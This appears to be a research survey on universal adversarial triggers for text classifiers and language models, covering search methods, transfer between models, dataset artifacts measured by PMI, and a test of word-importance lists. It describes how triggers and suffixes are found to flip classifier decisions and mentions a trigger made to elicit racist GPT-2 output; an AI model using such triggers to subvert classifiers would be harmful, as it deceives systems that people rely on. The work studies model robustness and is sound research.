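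### Triggers that look like ordinary English

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. Its words occur 14 times on average in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews, according to *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Song, Yu and colleagues wanted triggers that a reader might overlook, so they searched a text generator's outputs instead of separate words.

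Song and colleagues use a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They adjust these numbers along the gradient of the classifier's loss, but keep them within a fixed distance of their starting values, because numbers unlike those the generator was trained on tend to produce nonsense. They repeat this search from 256 random starting points, then rank the resulting phrases by a score that combines the classifier's accuracy (lower is better) with the phrase's fluency, measured using the language model GPT-2.

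With sentiment words banned, the eight-word trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. The method of Wallace and colleagues lowered it to 15.5% on the same classifier. On negative reviews, the new method lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 8.6%, and the older one lowered it to 2.9%. The more fluent triggers were therefore slightly less effective.

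Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the new triggers with the older ones. The workers found the new trigger more natural in 78% of judgements, and in 61% when the triggers were attached to reviews. When they judged texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with new triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with older triggers and 83% of unaltered reviews.

A trigger phrase that makes sense can also change the tone of a review. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" contains no word from the banned list, but an accident suggests something bad. The trigger against negative reviews contains "deeply affected", which might come from a favourable review. A list of banned words can't exclude sentiment carried by a whole phrase, so the validity condition becomes harder to check as triggers become more natural.

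Arockiaraj and colleagues made triggers readable in a different way. They kept the search of Wallace and colleagues but restricted it to common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised sequences to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their best triggers lowered accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones, which is lower than in the original experiments. However, one of the triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", so the results cannot be compared with those from searches that exclude sentiment words. It would also be odd to count "negative" as a classification error when a review begins with that phrase.

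They also tried a hundred rounds of searching for new triggers and retraining the classifier on reviews with those triggers attached. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

### Triggers on classifiers that the search did not use

The search needs gradients, and computing them usually requires full access to the classifier. An attacker without access could run the search on a similar classifier and hope that the trigger transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. In the SNLI experiment, triggers found using two other classifiers lowered DA-ELMo's accuracy on entailment pairs by an average of 90.3 percentage points, slightly more than they lowered the accuracy of those two. But all three classifiers were trained on the same data, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have learned the same patterns.

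Song and colleagues tested whether triggers transfer between an LSTM and BERT on film reviews. Triggers found on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.9 points on positive reviews and 51.2 points on negative ones. Triggers found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.3 and 25.3 points, respectively. Triggers also transferred between LSTM classifiers trained on two different collections of film reviews, with drops of between 18 and 34 points. These drops are too large for the effect to be limited to one trained model, but a trigger's strength on one classifier was a poor predictor of its strength on another.

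Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, traced some of the unevenness to the embeddings. They combined three kinds of network with several sets of ready-made word embeddings. On Yelp reviews, they took a trigger found on an LSTM with FastText embeddings and tried it on two convolutional networks. It was 80% as successful as a trigger made for the target network when that network also used FastText, but had no success when the network used GloVe. On the film reviews of SST-2, the same comparison gave 100% and 91%, so shared embeddings are not always necessary for a trigger to transfer.

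Classifiers built on BERT's embeddings were usually harder to attack. On SST-2, triggers succeeded on 100% of the examples for a convolutional network with GloVe embeddings and on 25% with BERT embeddings. On AG News, success rates with BERT embeddings ranged from 0% to 6%. The AG News rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because Li and colleagues targeted only the business class, which Behjati and colleagues had found much harder to reach than science and technology.

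BERT is also less secure when developers train the whole model for a task, as is common, instead of keeping its embeddings fixed as Li and colleagues did. *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on fully trained versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. It measured the fooling rate, the share of all predictions that change when the trigger is added. On SST-2, the method of Wallace and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 29.7% against BERT with one word, 42.1% with three and 50.8% with six. When two classes are equally common, a trigger that sends every text to one of them changes only about half the predictions, because the rest were already in that class. A fooling rate near 50% therefore means that the trigger sends almost every text to one class. Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues excluded symbols and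 special tokens from the search but allowed sentiment words, which probably made the task easier.

Tsymboi and colleagues' own method looks for triggers that cause the largest change in one of the model's hidden layers, the stages between the embeddings and the output. Against the model used in the search, it performed about as well as the older method. With triggers of up to six words, its average fooling rate across models and datasets was 43.2%, compared with 43.1% for the older method. But its three-word triggers transferred better to other models, with an average fooling rate of about 40% instead of 30%. Tsymboi and colleagues estimate that trying all the layers and settings took 325 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with five for the older method.

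### Language models and current classifiers

Developers now often use a general language model as a classifier by asking it a question and comparing the probabilities of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) searched for triggers of four to ten tokens against three small language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They put the trigger after the text and trained it on five tasks at once, including sentiment and inference.

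The search excludes the answer words because a trigger containing "yes" could raise the probability of "yes" by mere repetition. The loss also accounts for how probable each answer is when the model sees no text, because a model may favour "yes" whatever the question. Soor and colleagues report that the triggers lowered accuracy across the tasks and that a trigger found on one model also worked on the others. But some of the models were already poor classifiers. Without worked examples in the prompt, TinyLlama classified only 45% of SST-2 sentences correctly, which is no better than guessing, so a further drop in its accuracy would mean little.

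The weakness extends beyond small or old models. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found one text for each dataset that, when added to documents not used in the search, reversed 43% of a current commercial classifier's correct, confident decisions, while a neutral note reversed none.

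## Why do universal triggers work?

The search that finds a universal trigger does not show why the trigger works. For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues traced most of their triggers to dataset artifacts, which are patterns that come from how a dataset was made and predict the label without being a reason for it. Good evidence supports this explanation, but it fits some tasks and triggers much better than others.

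### Words that give away the label

The premises in SNLI are image captions. For each caption, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses, one that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. Many took shortcuts. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), "sleeping" was a handy way to contradict any activity, and "naked" to contradict any description of clothing. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were also strong signs of contradiction. A classifier given only the hypotheses could label about two thirds of SNLI correctly, compared with one third by guessing.

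Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word *w* goes with a class *c*:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\, p(c)}$$

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label, *p*(*w*) is the share that contain the word, and *p*(*c*) is the share that have the label. Suppose there are 9,000 hypotheses, 3,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 90 of them, of which 80 are contradictions. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 30 of the 90 would be contradictions. The ratio of the actual count to the expected count is 80/30, or 2.67, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.98. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the word is rarer with that label than expected by chance.

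Rare words distort the ranking. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, which ranks it above "nobody". Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, as earlier researchers had done. "Nobody" then has 180 contradictions out of 390 and a PMI of 0.33, while the word that occurs once has 101 out of 301 and a PMI of 0.01.

They ranked every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label and checked where their trigger words ranked. The table gives percentiles, with 100 being the strongest association with the label the trigger was meant to produce.

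| Target label | Trigger words above the 95th percentile | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody (100.0), sleeping (99.99), cats (99.99), nothing (99.96), sleeps (99.88), never (99.72), aliens (99.36), alien (99.10), zombies (98.53), none (97.11) | |
| Neutral | winning (100.0), vacation (99.99), favorite (99.98), brothers (99.94), siblings (99.89), joyously (99.78), nervous (98.45), anniversary (98.31) | underpaid (75.24), adoptive (27.23) |
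| Entailment | least (99.99), near (99.95), device (99.80), objects (99.78), not (95.63) | calories (84.84), abilities (69.45), exert (60.13), environments (30.84), conspicuous (22.10) |

Words drawn at random would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, but 23 of the 30 are above 95. Five of the seven exceptions were meant to produce entailment, which triggers hardly ever did. The search always returns its best candidates, even when none works well, so it is not surprising that some of these words have little to do with the label.

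Wallace and colleagues also chose words from the data that had a high PMI for contradiction and tested them as triggers. Adding "no" to the front of the hypotheses in entailment pairs cut the DA classifier's accuracy from 89.46% to 2.26%, while "tv" cut it to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. This is weaker evidence than the percentiles because Wallace and colleagues report no similar test of words with a low PMI. Even the randomly sampled word "sisters" had a similar effect in Arockiaraj and colleagues' experiment.

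*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) found triggers without using any of the data. It first searched for word sequences to which the classifier gave a high probability for one class, then used these artificial texts in place of real ones to search for triggers. For ESIM, this again produced "nobody", which is good evidence that the trained classifier had learned the association. Triggers found using artificial hypotheses without premises worked just as well. However, the words in the artificial SNLI texts had an average PMI percentile of only 68 to 71, where random words would average 50. Much of what the classifier treated as typical of a class therefore had no strong association with that class in the data.

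### Artifacts in newer data and models

More recent datasets have similar problems. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test pairs and 88% of the pairs with GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same giveaway words as the crowd workers, and used them more consistently.

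Newer classifiers also learn these patterns. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a test of RoBERTa with premises that contained no useful information. The model was 23.3 percentage points more accurate on hypotheses known to contain giveaway patterns than on those without them, where it did worse than chance. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a classifier given only hypotheses were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

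It is less clear how much of a trigger's strength comes from such associations. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) attacked a classifier that recognised about 80% of unfair clauses in online terms of service. Inserting the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" lowered this only to about 76%. Inserting the top eight by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by *p*(*w*, *c*) and so favours common words, lowered it to about 60%. An eight-token trigger from a gradient search lowered it to 16.9%. Words chosen by association alone thus achieved at most about a third of the trigger's drop. The gradient search could also look for words that work well together, whereas the two rankings score each word separately.

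*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports the opposite pattern in automatic essay marking, where the most harmful triggers had the lowest PMI with the grades they affected most. Many of the triggers were archaic or rare words such as "yawing", for which PMI is unreliable.

### Why contradictions are harder to change

The five strongest words against entailment pairs lowered accuracy by an average of 89 to 90 points, depending on the classifier, and those against neutral pairs by 64 to 81. Those against contradiction pairs lowered it by an average of only 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA-ELMo. Singla and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Their triggers lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradiction pairs from 79% to about 64–68%, but lowered its accuracy on entailment pairs to close to zero.

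Wallace and colleagues suspect that the reason is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Naik and colleagues had already suspected that classifiers treat shared words as a sign of entailment. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that classifiers trained in the usual way almost always predicted entailment for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words but differ in meaning. An attacker can't exploit this with a trigger, because the trigger is the same for every pair, while the words that would raise the overlap differ from one premise to the next. A trigger word that is missing from the premise lowers the overlap. For example, adding "nobody" to a four-word hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise reduces the overlap from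 100% to 80%.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured how word overlap between premise and hypothesis affects a BERT classifier's accuracy. When every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, BERT got 99.7% of entailment pairs right but only 13.3% of non-entailment pairs. When the overlap was between 80% and 100%, it got 92.9% and 83.0% right, so most of the bias towards entailment disappeared when a few words didn't match. When the overlap was above zero but below 20%, it got 55.5% of entailment pairs and 96.7% of non-entailment pairs right.

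This bias against entailment at low overlap helps explain why even a random word can lower accuracy on entailment pairs so much. It is probably not the whole explanation, because BERT's accuracy on these pairs stayed above 55% at every level of overlap, whereas adding "nobody" brought other classifiers' accuracy close to zero.

Overlap does not fully explain the asymmetry either. It can explain why the strongest words against contradiction pairs made DA predict entailment for fewer than 3% of them. But these words were meant to produce neutral predictions, and they did so for at most 36% of the pairs, whereas "championship" did so for 98% of entailment pairs. One possible reason is that a false statement usually remains false when a detail is added, while a true one may become uncertain. If so, some contradiction pairs appear robust only because contradiction is still the correct label.

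Single-word PMI also misses overlap, because overlap is a relation between two texts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT classifier got only 9.5% of pairs right when the overlap was high but the premise did not entail the hypothesis. Retraining BERT to discount artifacts found by PMI raised accuracy on these pairs to 40.1%. Using artifacts found by a search that could also combine features of the premise and the hypothesis raised it to 54.3%, though that figure varied widely between training runs.

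### Reading comprehension

The artifact explanation is much weaker for SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions. They searched for words to put around it that would make the model give this answer for any paragraph and any question of that type. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the false one exactly. The main target was BiDAF, an older model.

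To look for artifacts, they computed the PMI between each type of question and the four words on either side of the correct answers. Some trigger words scored very high. "Because", which is in the "why" trigger, has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question. Other trigger words scored very low. For example, "how" is in the "who" trigger but never occurs within four words before the answer to a "who" question.

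They then built twenty triggers for each question type by choosing at random from the ten words with the highest PMI, and kept the one that worked best across five models. The table gives success rates against BiDAF in percent.

| Question type | False answer alone | High-PMI words | Trigger from the search | Same trigger, words shuffled (average) | Same trigger, at the end of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
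| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 37.4 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 13.5 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 13.9 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 31.6 |

Except on "who" questions, high-PMI words did barely better than the false answer alone. Simple associations between words and question types therefore can't explain most of the triggers' success. Twenty random combinations are a small sample, though, and a better arrangement of the same words might have worked.

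Wallace and colleagues also tested the triggers on questions cut down to their question word ("when was the battle?" became "when?"). The triggers succeeded 100% of the time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time on "why" questions. In another experiment, replacing only "new york" in the trigger with "los angeles" gave a success rate of 49.2%, higher than with the original answer. The trigger seems to work by making a phrase of the right type look like an answer. The other words of the question are the main thing that stops the model from choosing that phrase every time.

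### Word order and position

PMI does not account for word order, but the "why" trigger depends on it almost completely. In that trigger, "because" and a colon come directly before the false answer, and shuffling usually moves them away. Even the best of ten shuffled versions succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Shuffling reduced the "where" trigger's success rate much less on average, and its best shuffled version worked nearly as well as the original.

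Position also has no consistent effect. Wallace and colleagues optimised their triggers for the start of the paragraph, but moving them to the end raised the success rate of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 37.4% and cut that of the "who" trigger from 34.4% to 13.5%. Xu and colleagues found that their triggers against the terms-of-service classifier worked best at the beginning of a clause. In ordinary document classification, Liu and colleagues found that shuffling a universal trigger or dropping its key words removed nearly all its effect.

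If a trigger fails after its words are shuffled, the classifier must be responding to their order as well as to the words themselves. A list of the words and their individual associations with a class therefore cannot fully explain why the trigger works.

### Triggers that look like nonsense

Some triggers have no obvious link to their effect. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, suggest that the model represents such a trigger as if it were meaningful text. A language model tends to represent texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, which can be pictured as neighbouring points in a space. On this account, the search finds a sequence of tokens whose point is near those of the texts it is meant to imitate, even though a person can't read the sequence.

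Their test used GPT-2, which generates text, and a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had built to produce racist output. They averaged the numbers from GPT-2's last layer over all the tokens of a text, which gave 768 numbers per text. They compared the trigger with groups of sentences, including the racist texts used in the original search, other racist texts, random English sentences and sentences about climate change. After they compressed the 768 numbers to between 3 and 250 numbers, the trigger was on average closest to the racist texts.

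This is only modest support. As Subhash and colleagues acknowledge, compression can give an incomplete picture of the distances. Closeness also doesn't show that the trigger works because of its position. Two other triggers, about vaccination and a flat Earth, were close to texts on both sides of those debates, so their position reflected the topic more than the opinion they were meant to produce. This is unsurprising, since both triggers contain words about their topics.

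The account has even less support for classifiers. Subhash and colleagues used a five-token trigger to reduce the accuracy of DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, but they left the geometry of sentiment triggers for future work. Finding that a trigger moves a review's representation towards those of negative reviews would not explain why the trigger works. A classifier computes its prediction from that representation, so any successful trigger must move it across the boundary between the classes. An explanation would have to show why the particular words in the trigger do so.

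In another geometric theory, neural networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Small changes to many unrelated features could then add up to a large change in the one that matters. If this happens in text classifiers, a trigger word might work even if it isn't associated with the target class in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experimental support for the theory, but only in toy models and an image classifier.

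Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) also found direct evidence of what nonsense sequences contain, though in text generation rather than classification. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, they searched for ten-token prompts that made a language model produce a chosen continuation. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. Of the rest, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace.

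*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that replacing a token generally changed the output more in nonsense prompts than in natural ones, which seems to conflict with the result from Rakotonirina and colleagues. However, that experiment always used the same unknown-word marker as the replacement, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of real tokens. The results can both be true, because many tokens may have workable substitutes even if the unknown-word marker is not one of them.

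### What an analyst can infer from a trigger

A trigger suggests a hypothesis about what a classifier has learned, which the analyst then has to test. "Nobody" is a convincing case because its PMI with the label it produces is higher than any other word's, the search finds it even without the data, and there is a plausible explanation of how crowd workers introduced the pattern. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is much less informative. Wallace and colleagues give no PMI for these words, which occur 14 times on average in the film-review data. With 100 added to each count, even a word whose 14 occurrences were all in negative reviews would have a PMI of just 0.06. The classifier may have learned a strong association from a few examples, or the words' embeddings may affect it for some other reason.

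A trigger can include words that help against one model but not another. When Wallace and colleagues tested the SQuAD triggers on BiDAF, removing any word made them less effective. On a model with ELMo embeddings, removing some words made them more effective, raising the success rate on "why" questions from 49.7% to 72.9%. Such words reveal little about patterns that other models learn from the same data.

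A strong association in the data does not show that the classifier has learned something wrong. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive opinions. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, so "pizza" is an unreliable clue, while "amazing" is part of what makes the review positive. PMI can't distinguish the two cases, and Eisenstein argues that distinguishing them always requires knowledge of the task.

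A word can also matter without being associated with either class. Suppose that positive reviews consist equally of "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones equally of "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Each of these words is equally common in both classes and so has a PMI of zero, yet replacing "was" with "wasn't" always reverses the opinion. An analyst who found "wasn't" in a trigger and looked only at its PMI would wrongly conclude that the classifier had no good reason to respond to it.

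## How does the appended-sentence test check a list of highlighted words?

Mor and colleagues used the appended-sentence test to find out whether words that an explanation method had marked as important would change a classifier's predictions. An analyst who finds a trigger starts instead with words that change predictions and must work out why. Mor and colleagues' paper, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2024, is mostly about producing lists of important words quickly, and it reports the test in one table near the end. A word's place on such a list depends on the formula that combines the explanations of individual documents, and different formulas give very different lists.

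### From anchors to a ranked list

The anchor method searches for words that keep a document's prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. Mor and colleagues run it on a whole collection of documents, then compute two counts for every word *w* and class *c*. *A*⁺(*w*, *c*) is the number of times the word occurs as an anchor in documents that the classifier assigns to the class, and *A*⁻(*w*, *c*) is the number of times it occurs in those documents without being an anchor.

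The simplest formula goes back to Ribeiro and colleagues, who proposed it for LIME. They added up the sizes of a word's weights over all documents and took the square root. With anchors, which are either present or absent, this becomes

$$G_{\text{sq}}(w,c) = \sqrt{A^{+}(w,c)}$$

Taking the square root doesn't change the order, so the formula ranks words by how often they are anchors. This favours common words, because the anchor method makes occasional mistakes and a word that occurs thousands of times will be wrongly marked as an anchor many times.

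Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected to the square root for this reason and proposed dividing by the number of occurrences. For anchors, their average score is

$$G_{\text{av}}(w,c) = \frac{A^{+}(w,c)}{A^{+}(w,c) + A^{-}(w,c)}$$

This has the opposite fault. A word that occurs once and is an anchor there gets the highest possible score, even though it can hardly matter to the collection.

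Mor and colleagues designed a third formula, the probabilistic score, to avoid both faults. They assume that only a share α of the tokens marked as anchors are real ones, and that the rest are mistakes. Real anchors follow one distribution of words, *q*, while mistaken anchors follow the same distribution as ordinary words, *p*. A word's expected share of all the marked anchors is then α*q* + (1 − α)*p*. Its share of the non-anchors gives an estimate of *p*, and solving for *q* gives

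$$\tilde{q}(w,c) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^{+}(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^{+}(w',c)} \;-\; \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\cdot\frac{A^{-}(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^{-}(w',c)}$$

The sums run over all the words in the class. In the experiments, α is 0.5, which amounts to assuming that half of the marked anchors are mistakes. The score is then twice the word's share of the anchors, minus its share of the non-anchors.

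An invented example shows how far the three formulas can disagree. Suppose the reviews in one class contain 1,000 anchor occurrences and 99,000 non-anchor occurrences, including these three words:

| Word | Anchor occurrences | Non-anchor occurrences | Square-root score | Average score | Probabilistic score (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 4,950 | 7.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| broke | 40 | 10 | 6.32 | 0.80 | 0.0799 |
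| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root ranks "the" first, although "the" is an anchor only 1% of the time, the same rate as for all words together. The average ranks "mouths" first based on a single occurrence. The probabilistic score ranks "broke" first. "Broke" makes up 4% of the anchors and almost none of the non-anchors, so its score is 2 × 0.04 − 10/99,000, or 0.0799.

The probabilistic score does not remove "the", however. The word makes up 5% of both the anchors and the non-anchors, so it scores 0.05 whatever the value of α, far above "mouths". The order of the first two words depends on α. When α is 1, meaning the method makes no mistakes, the score is the word's share of the anchors and "the" comes first again. "Broke" ranks first once α falls slightly below 0.8. The choice of 0.5 is not based on a measurement of the anchor method's real error rate.

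A word with a larger share of the non-anchors than of the anchors can get a negative score, which can't be a probability. Mor and colleagues therefore smooth the scores into valid probabilities without changing the ranking of the words.

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed a more complicated correction for tasks with many classes, where a word that is important for only one class gets a poor average. Their correction multiplies the square-root score by a factor that is high when a word's importance is concentrated in few classes. Mor and colleagues found that this correction made little difference because most words were anchors for at most one class.

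### What the lists look like

The lists for real reviews show the same faults as the invented example. One classifier sorts Amazon toy reviews into spam and genuine. For the genuine class, the average score produced "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths". The square root produced "not", "but", "it", "the", "disappointment", "to", "this", "broke", "was" and "small". The probabilistic list shares six of these words, including "not", "but" and "it", and its other four are "would", "waste", "only" and "price".

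Another list leaves out very common words. Its top words for genuine reviews include "small", "broke", "disappointed", "waste" and "cheap", while those for spam include "great", "love", "fun", "awesome" and "classic". Spam reviews in this collection mostly promote products, and genuine reviews contain more complaints. The genuine words also include the seemingly neutral "thought", which customers typically use to describe a disappointment, and 80% of the reviews that contain it are genuine.

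In a list for positive tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked fifteenth under the square root but fell to about 750th under the probabilistic score. "Co", probably a fragment of Twitter's shortened links, fell about as far. Mor and colleagues consider the probabilistic lists more useful because they contain fewer such words. But this judgement is partly about plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A classifier could actually respond to "but", since people who complain about a toy often begin by praising it.

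In *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021) remove or change groups of related words rather than only single words, then combine the effects over a collection into two scores for each class. They argue that changing one word often has very little effect on the prediction for a long text. Mor and colleagues met the same difficulty. Longer documents gave fewer anchors and less meaningful results, so they restricted every collection to documents of at most 200 characters, and their findings are therefore about very short texts.

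### Scoring a list by deletion

To compare the lists with something better than their own impressions, Mor and colleagues used a deletion test, which they adapted from van der Linden and colleagues. It removes the words on a list from the documents of the relevant class, one after another, and measures how far the classifier's probability for that class falls. The score is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve":

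$$\text{AOPC}^{k}(G,c) = \frac{1}{k+1}\ \underset{d \in S[c]}{\text{avg}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\hat{f}(d,c) - \hat{f}(d^{\,i},c)\right]$$

Here *G* is the formula that produced the list, *k* is the number of words on it, and *S*[*c*] is the set of documents the classifier assigns to class *c*. *f̂* gives the probability of that class, and *d*ⁱ is document *d* without the first *i* words of the list.

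For example, suppose a list has two words and the collection has one review, with a probability of 0.9. Removing the first word lowers the probability to 0.6, and removing the second as well lowers it to 0.5. The falls from the original value are 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is 0.7 divided by 3, or about 0.23. (The divisor is 3 because the original definition also counts the step before any deletion, where the fall is zero.)

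Because the deletions accumulate, the score can detect words that substitute for one another, such as several words of praise in one review. The fall then appears when the last of these words is deleted.

Mor and colleagues ran this test with lists of twenty words on four collections:

| Collection | Classes | Training documents | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus tweets | sentiment | 16,000 | 12,500 |
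| Tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma* | sentiment | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| Amazon toy and game reviews | spam or genuine | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Amazon home and kitchen reviews | spam or genuine | 12,000 | 9,000 |

The lists come from the test documents. The main results are for DeBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, with a similar pattern reported for BERT and for logistic regression, a much simpler model. A comparison ranking used no explanation method. It scored each word by the share of documents containing it that the classifier had assigned to the class. The probabilistic score did better than this ranking, so the anchors improved on counting alone.

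The better scores were much harder to tell apart. The probabilistic score's first few words consistently had the largest effect, but over the whole list it performed much like the square root and the class-weighted version, and only the average was clearly worse.

This result is nearly the reverse of what van der Linden and colleagues found. They used LIME to explain a classifier of 3,000 review sentences and another that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty subjects. Deleting words by the square-root score did only slightly better than deleting them at random. The average score did best on the review sentences, and the class-weighted score did best on the newsgroup posts.

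A difference between the two deletion tests may explain the reversal. Van der Linden and colleagues removed a fixed number of the highest-ranked words from every document. Under the square root, many of these deletions are wasted on words like "the". A rare word at the top of the ranking does no harm, because documents that lack it lose their next-ranked word instead. Mor and colleagues removed only the twenty words on the list, so documents containing none of them stayed the same. Twenty words that each occur once can change at most twenty documents out of thousands, so the average is bound to do badly on this test. Replacing LIME weights with anchors may also have contributed to the reversal.

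A simpler explanation for the similarity of the better scores is that their lists are largely the same. Mor and colleagues print nineteen words for positive coronavirus tweets under each of the two main formulas, and fourteen are on both lists. The first eight are the same words in almost the same order. AOPC also gives most weight to the top of the list, because it sums twenty terms, and the first deletion affects all of them while the last affects only one. If every word had the same fixed effect, the first eight would account for 63% of the score.

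A useless word further down the list has little effect on the AOPC score. Deleting "corona" from a tweet may leave the probability roughly where it was, but the falls from earlier deletions still count. AOPC can therefore show that a list contains influential words near the top without showing that every word on it is influential. To learn about "crude" or "classic" in particular, one has to test the word by itself.

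### The faster list used in the test

The words in the appended-text test come from a version of the probabilistic list that is faster to compute. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to process 10,000 documents with the original anchor software. Improvements to the code reduced this to a little over an hour, and a series of approximations gave a further speedup of up to thirty times.

The program starts with the documents that the classifier is most confident about and keeps a provisional list that the user can view while it runs. It skips any word that could not make the list even with the best possible results in the remaining documents, which cuts the running time by 30% to 40%. It considers 50 possible replacements for each hidden word instead of 500. It also requires less certainty that a word meets the threshold for an anchor, and it lowers that threshold for words that have often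 been anchors before, though never below 0.55.

The last change affects what the list means, because a word may have qualified in some documents even though the prediction held in far fewer than the usual 95% of altered versions. The fast and slow lists still share about 80% of their words, and some of the approximations even raised the AOPC score. Mor and colleagues take this as a sign that combining many documents makes up for less reliable decisions about each one.

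### The appended-text test step by step

Deletion applies to documents that the classifier already assigns to the class. The appended-text test uses documents with the opposite label and tries to move them into the class. Mor and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They chose one of the ten highest-ranked words for a class.
2. They wrote a short sentence containing it by hand.
3. They added this sentence to every document with the opposite label and ran the classifier again.
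4. They subtracted the new accuracy from the original accuracy to get the accuracy drop.
5. They replaced the highlighted word with a substitute, or simply deleted it, and measured the drop again.

For instance, "small" was one of the top words for genuine toy reviews. When the researchers added "It is just a small item" to all the spam reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points. When they added "It is just a usual item" instead, it fell by 8 points. The two sentences differ in only one word, and neither gives any information about whether a review is spam.

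The appended-text test is stricter than the test a word passes to become an anchor, because it keeps the whole original document, including everything that led the classifier to the opposite prediction. In the anchor test, the text around the word is changed randomly and may favour no class in particular.

The table gives all eight results. The first column shows the class whose list contains the word, and the second shows the sentence with the highlighted word and its substitute in brackets. The drops are in percentage points.

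| Class | Added sentence | Drop with highlighted word | Drop with substitute or deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine toy reviews | I was a bit (disappointed / unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Genuine toy reviews | It is just a (small / usual) item. | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| Spam toy reviews | This store contained (classic / board) games. | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Spam toy reviews | That game's theme is (love / animals). | 44 | 6 | 38 |
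| Positive tweets | I bought (hand / no word) sanitizers. | 44 | 2 | 42 |
| Positive tweets | People should (support / back) others more. | 62 | 1 | 61 |
| Negative tweets | People shouldn't fret over this (crisis / situation). | 62 | 2 | 60 |
| Negative tweets | The pandemic affected (crude / no word) oil prices. | 57 | 7 | 50 |
| **Mean** | | **51.6** | **3.5** | **48.1** |

The drops with the highlighted words range from 32 to 62 points, and no drop with the other version exceeds 8. The smallest difference between the two versions of a sentence is 30 points. This is the reverse of what Naik and colleagues found for the Nie and Bansal model, where a neutral phrase caused most of the drop and negation added little. In these eight cases, the length of the text and the presence of an extra sentence can't explain the result, because both versions share them.

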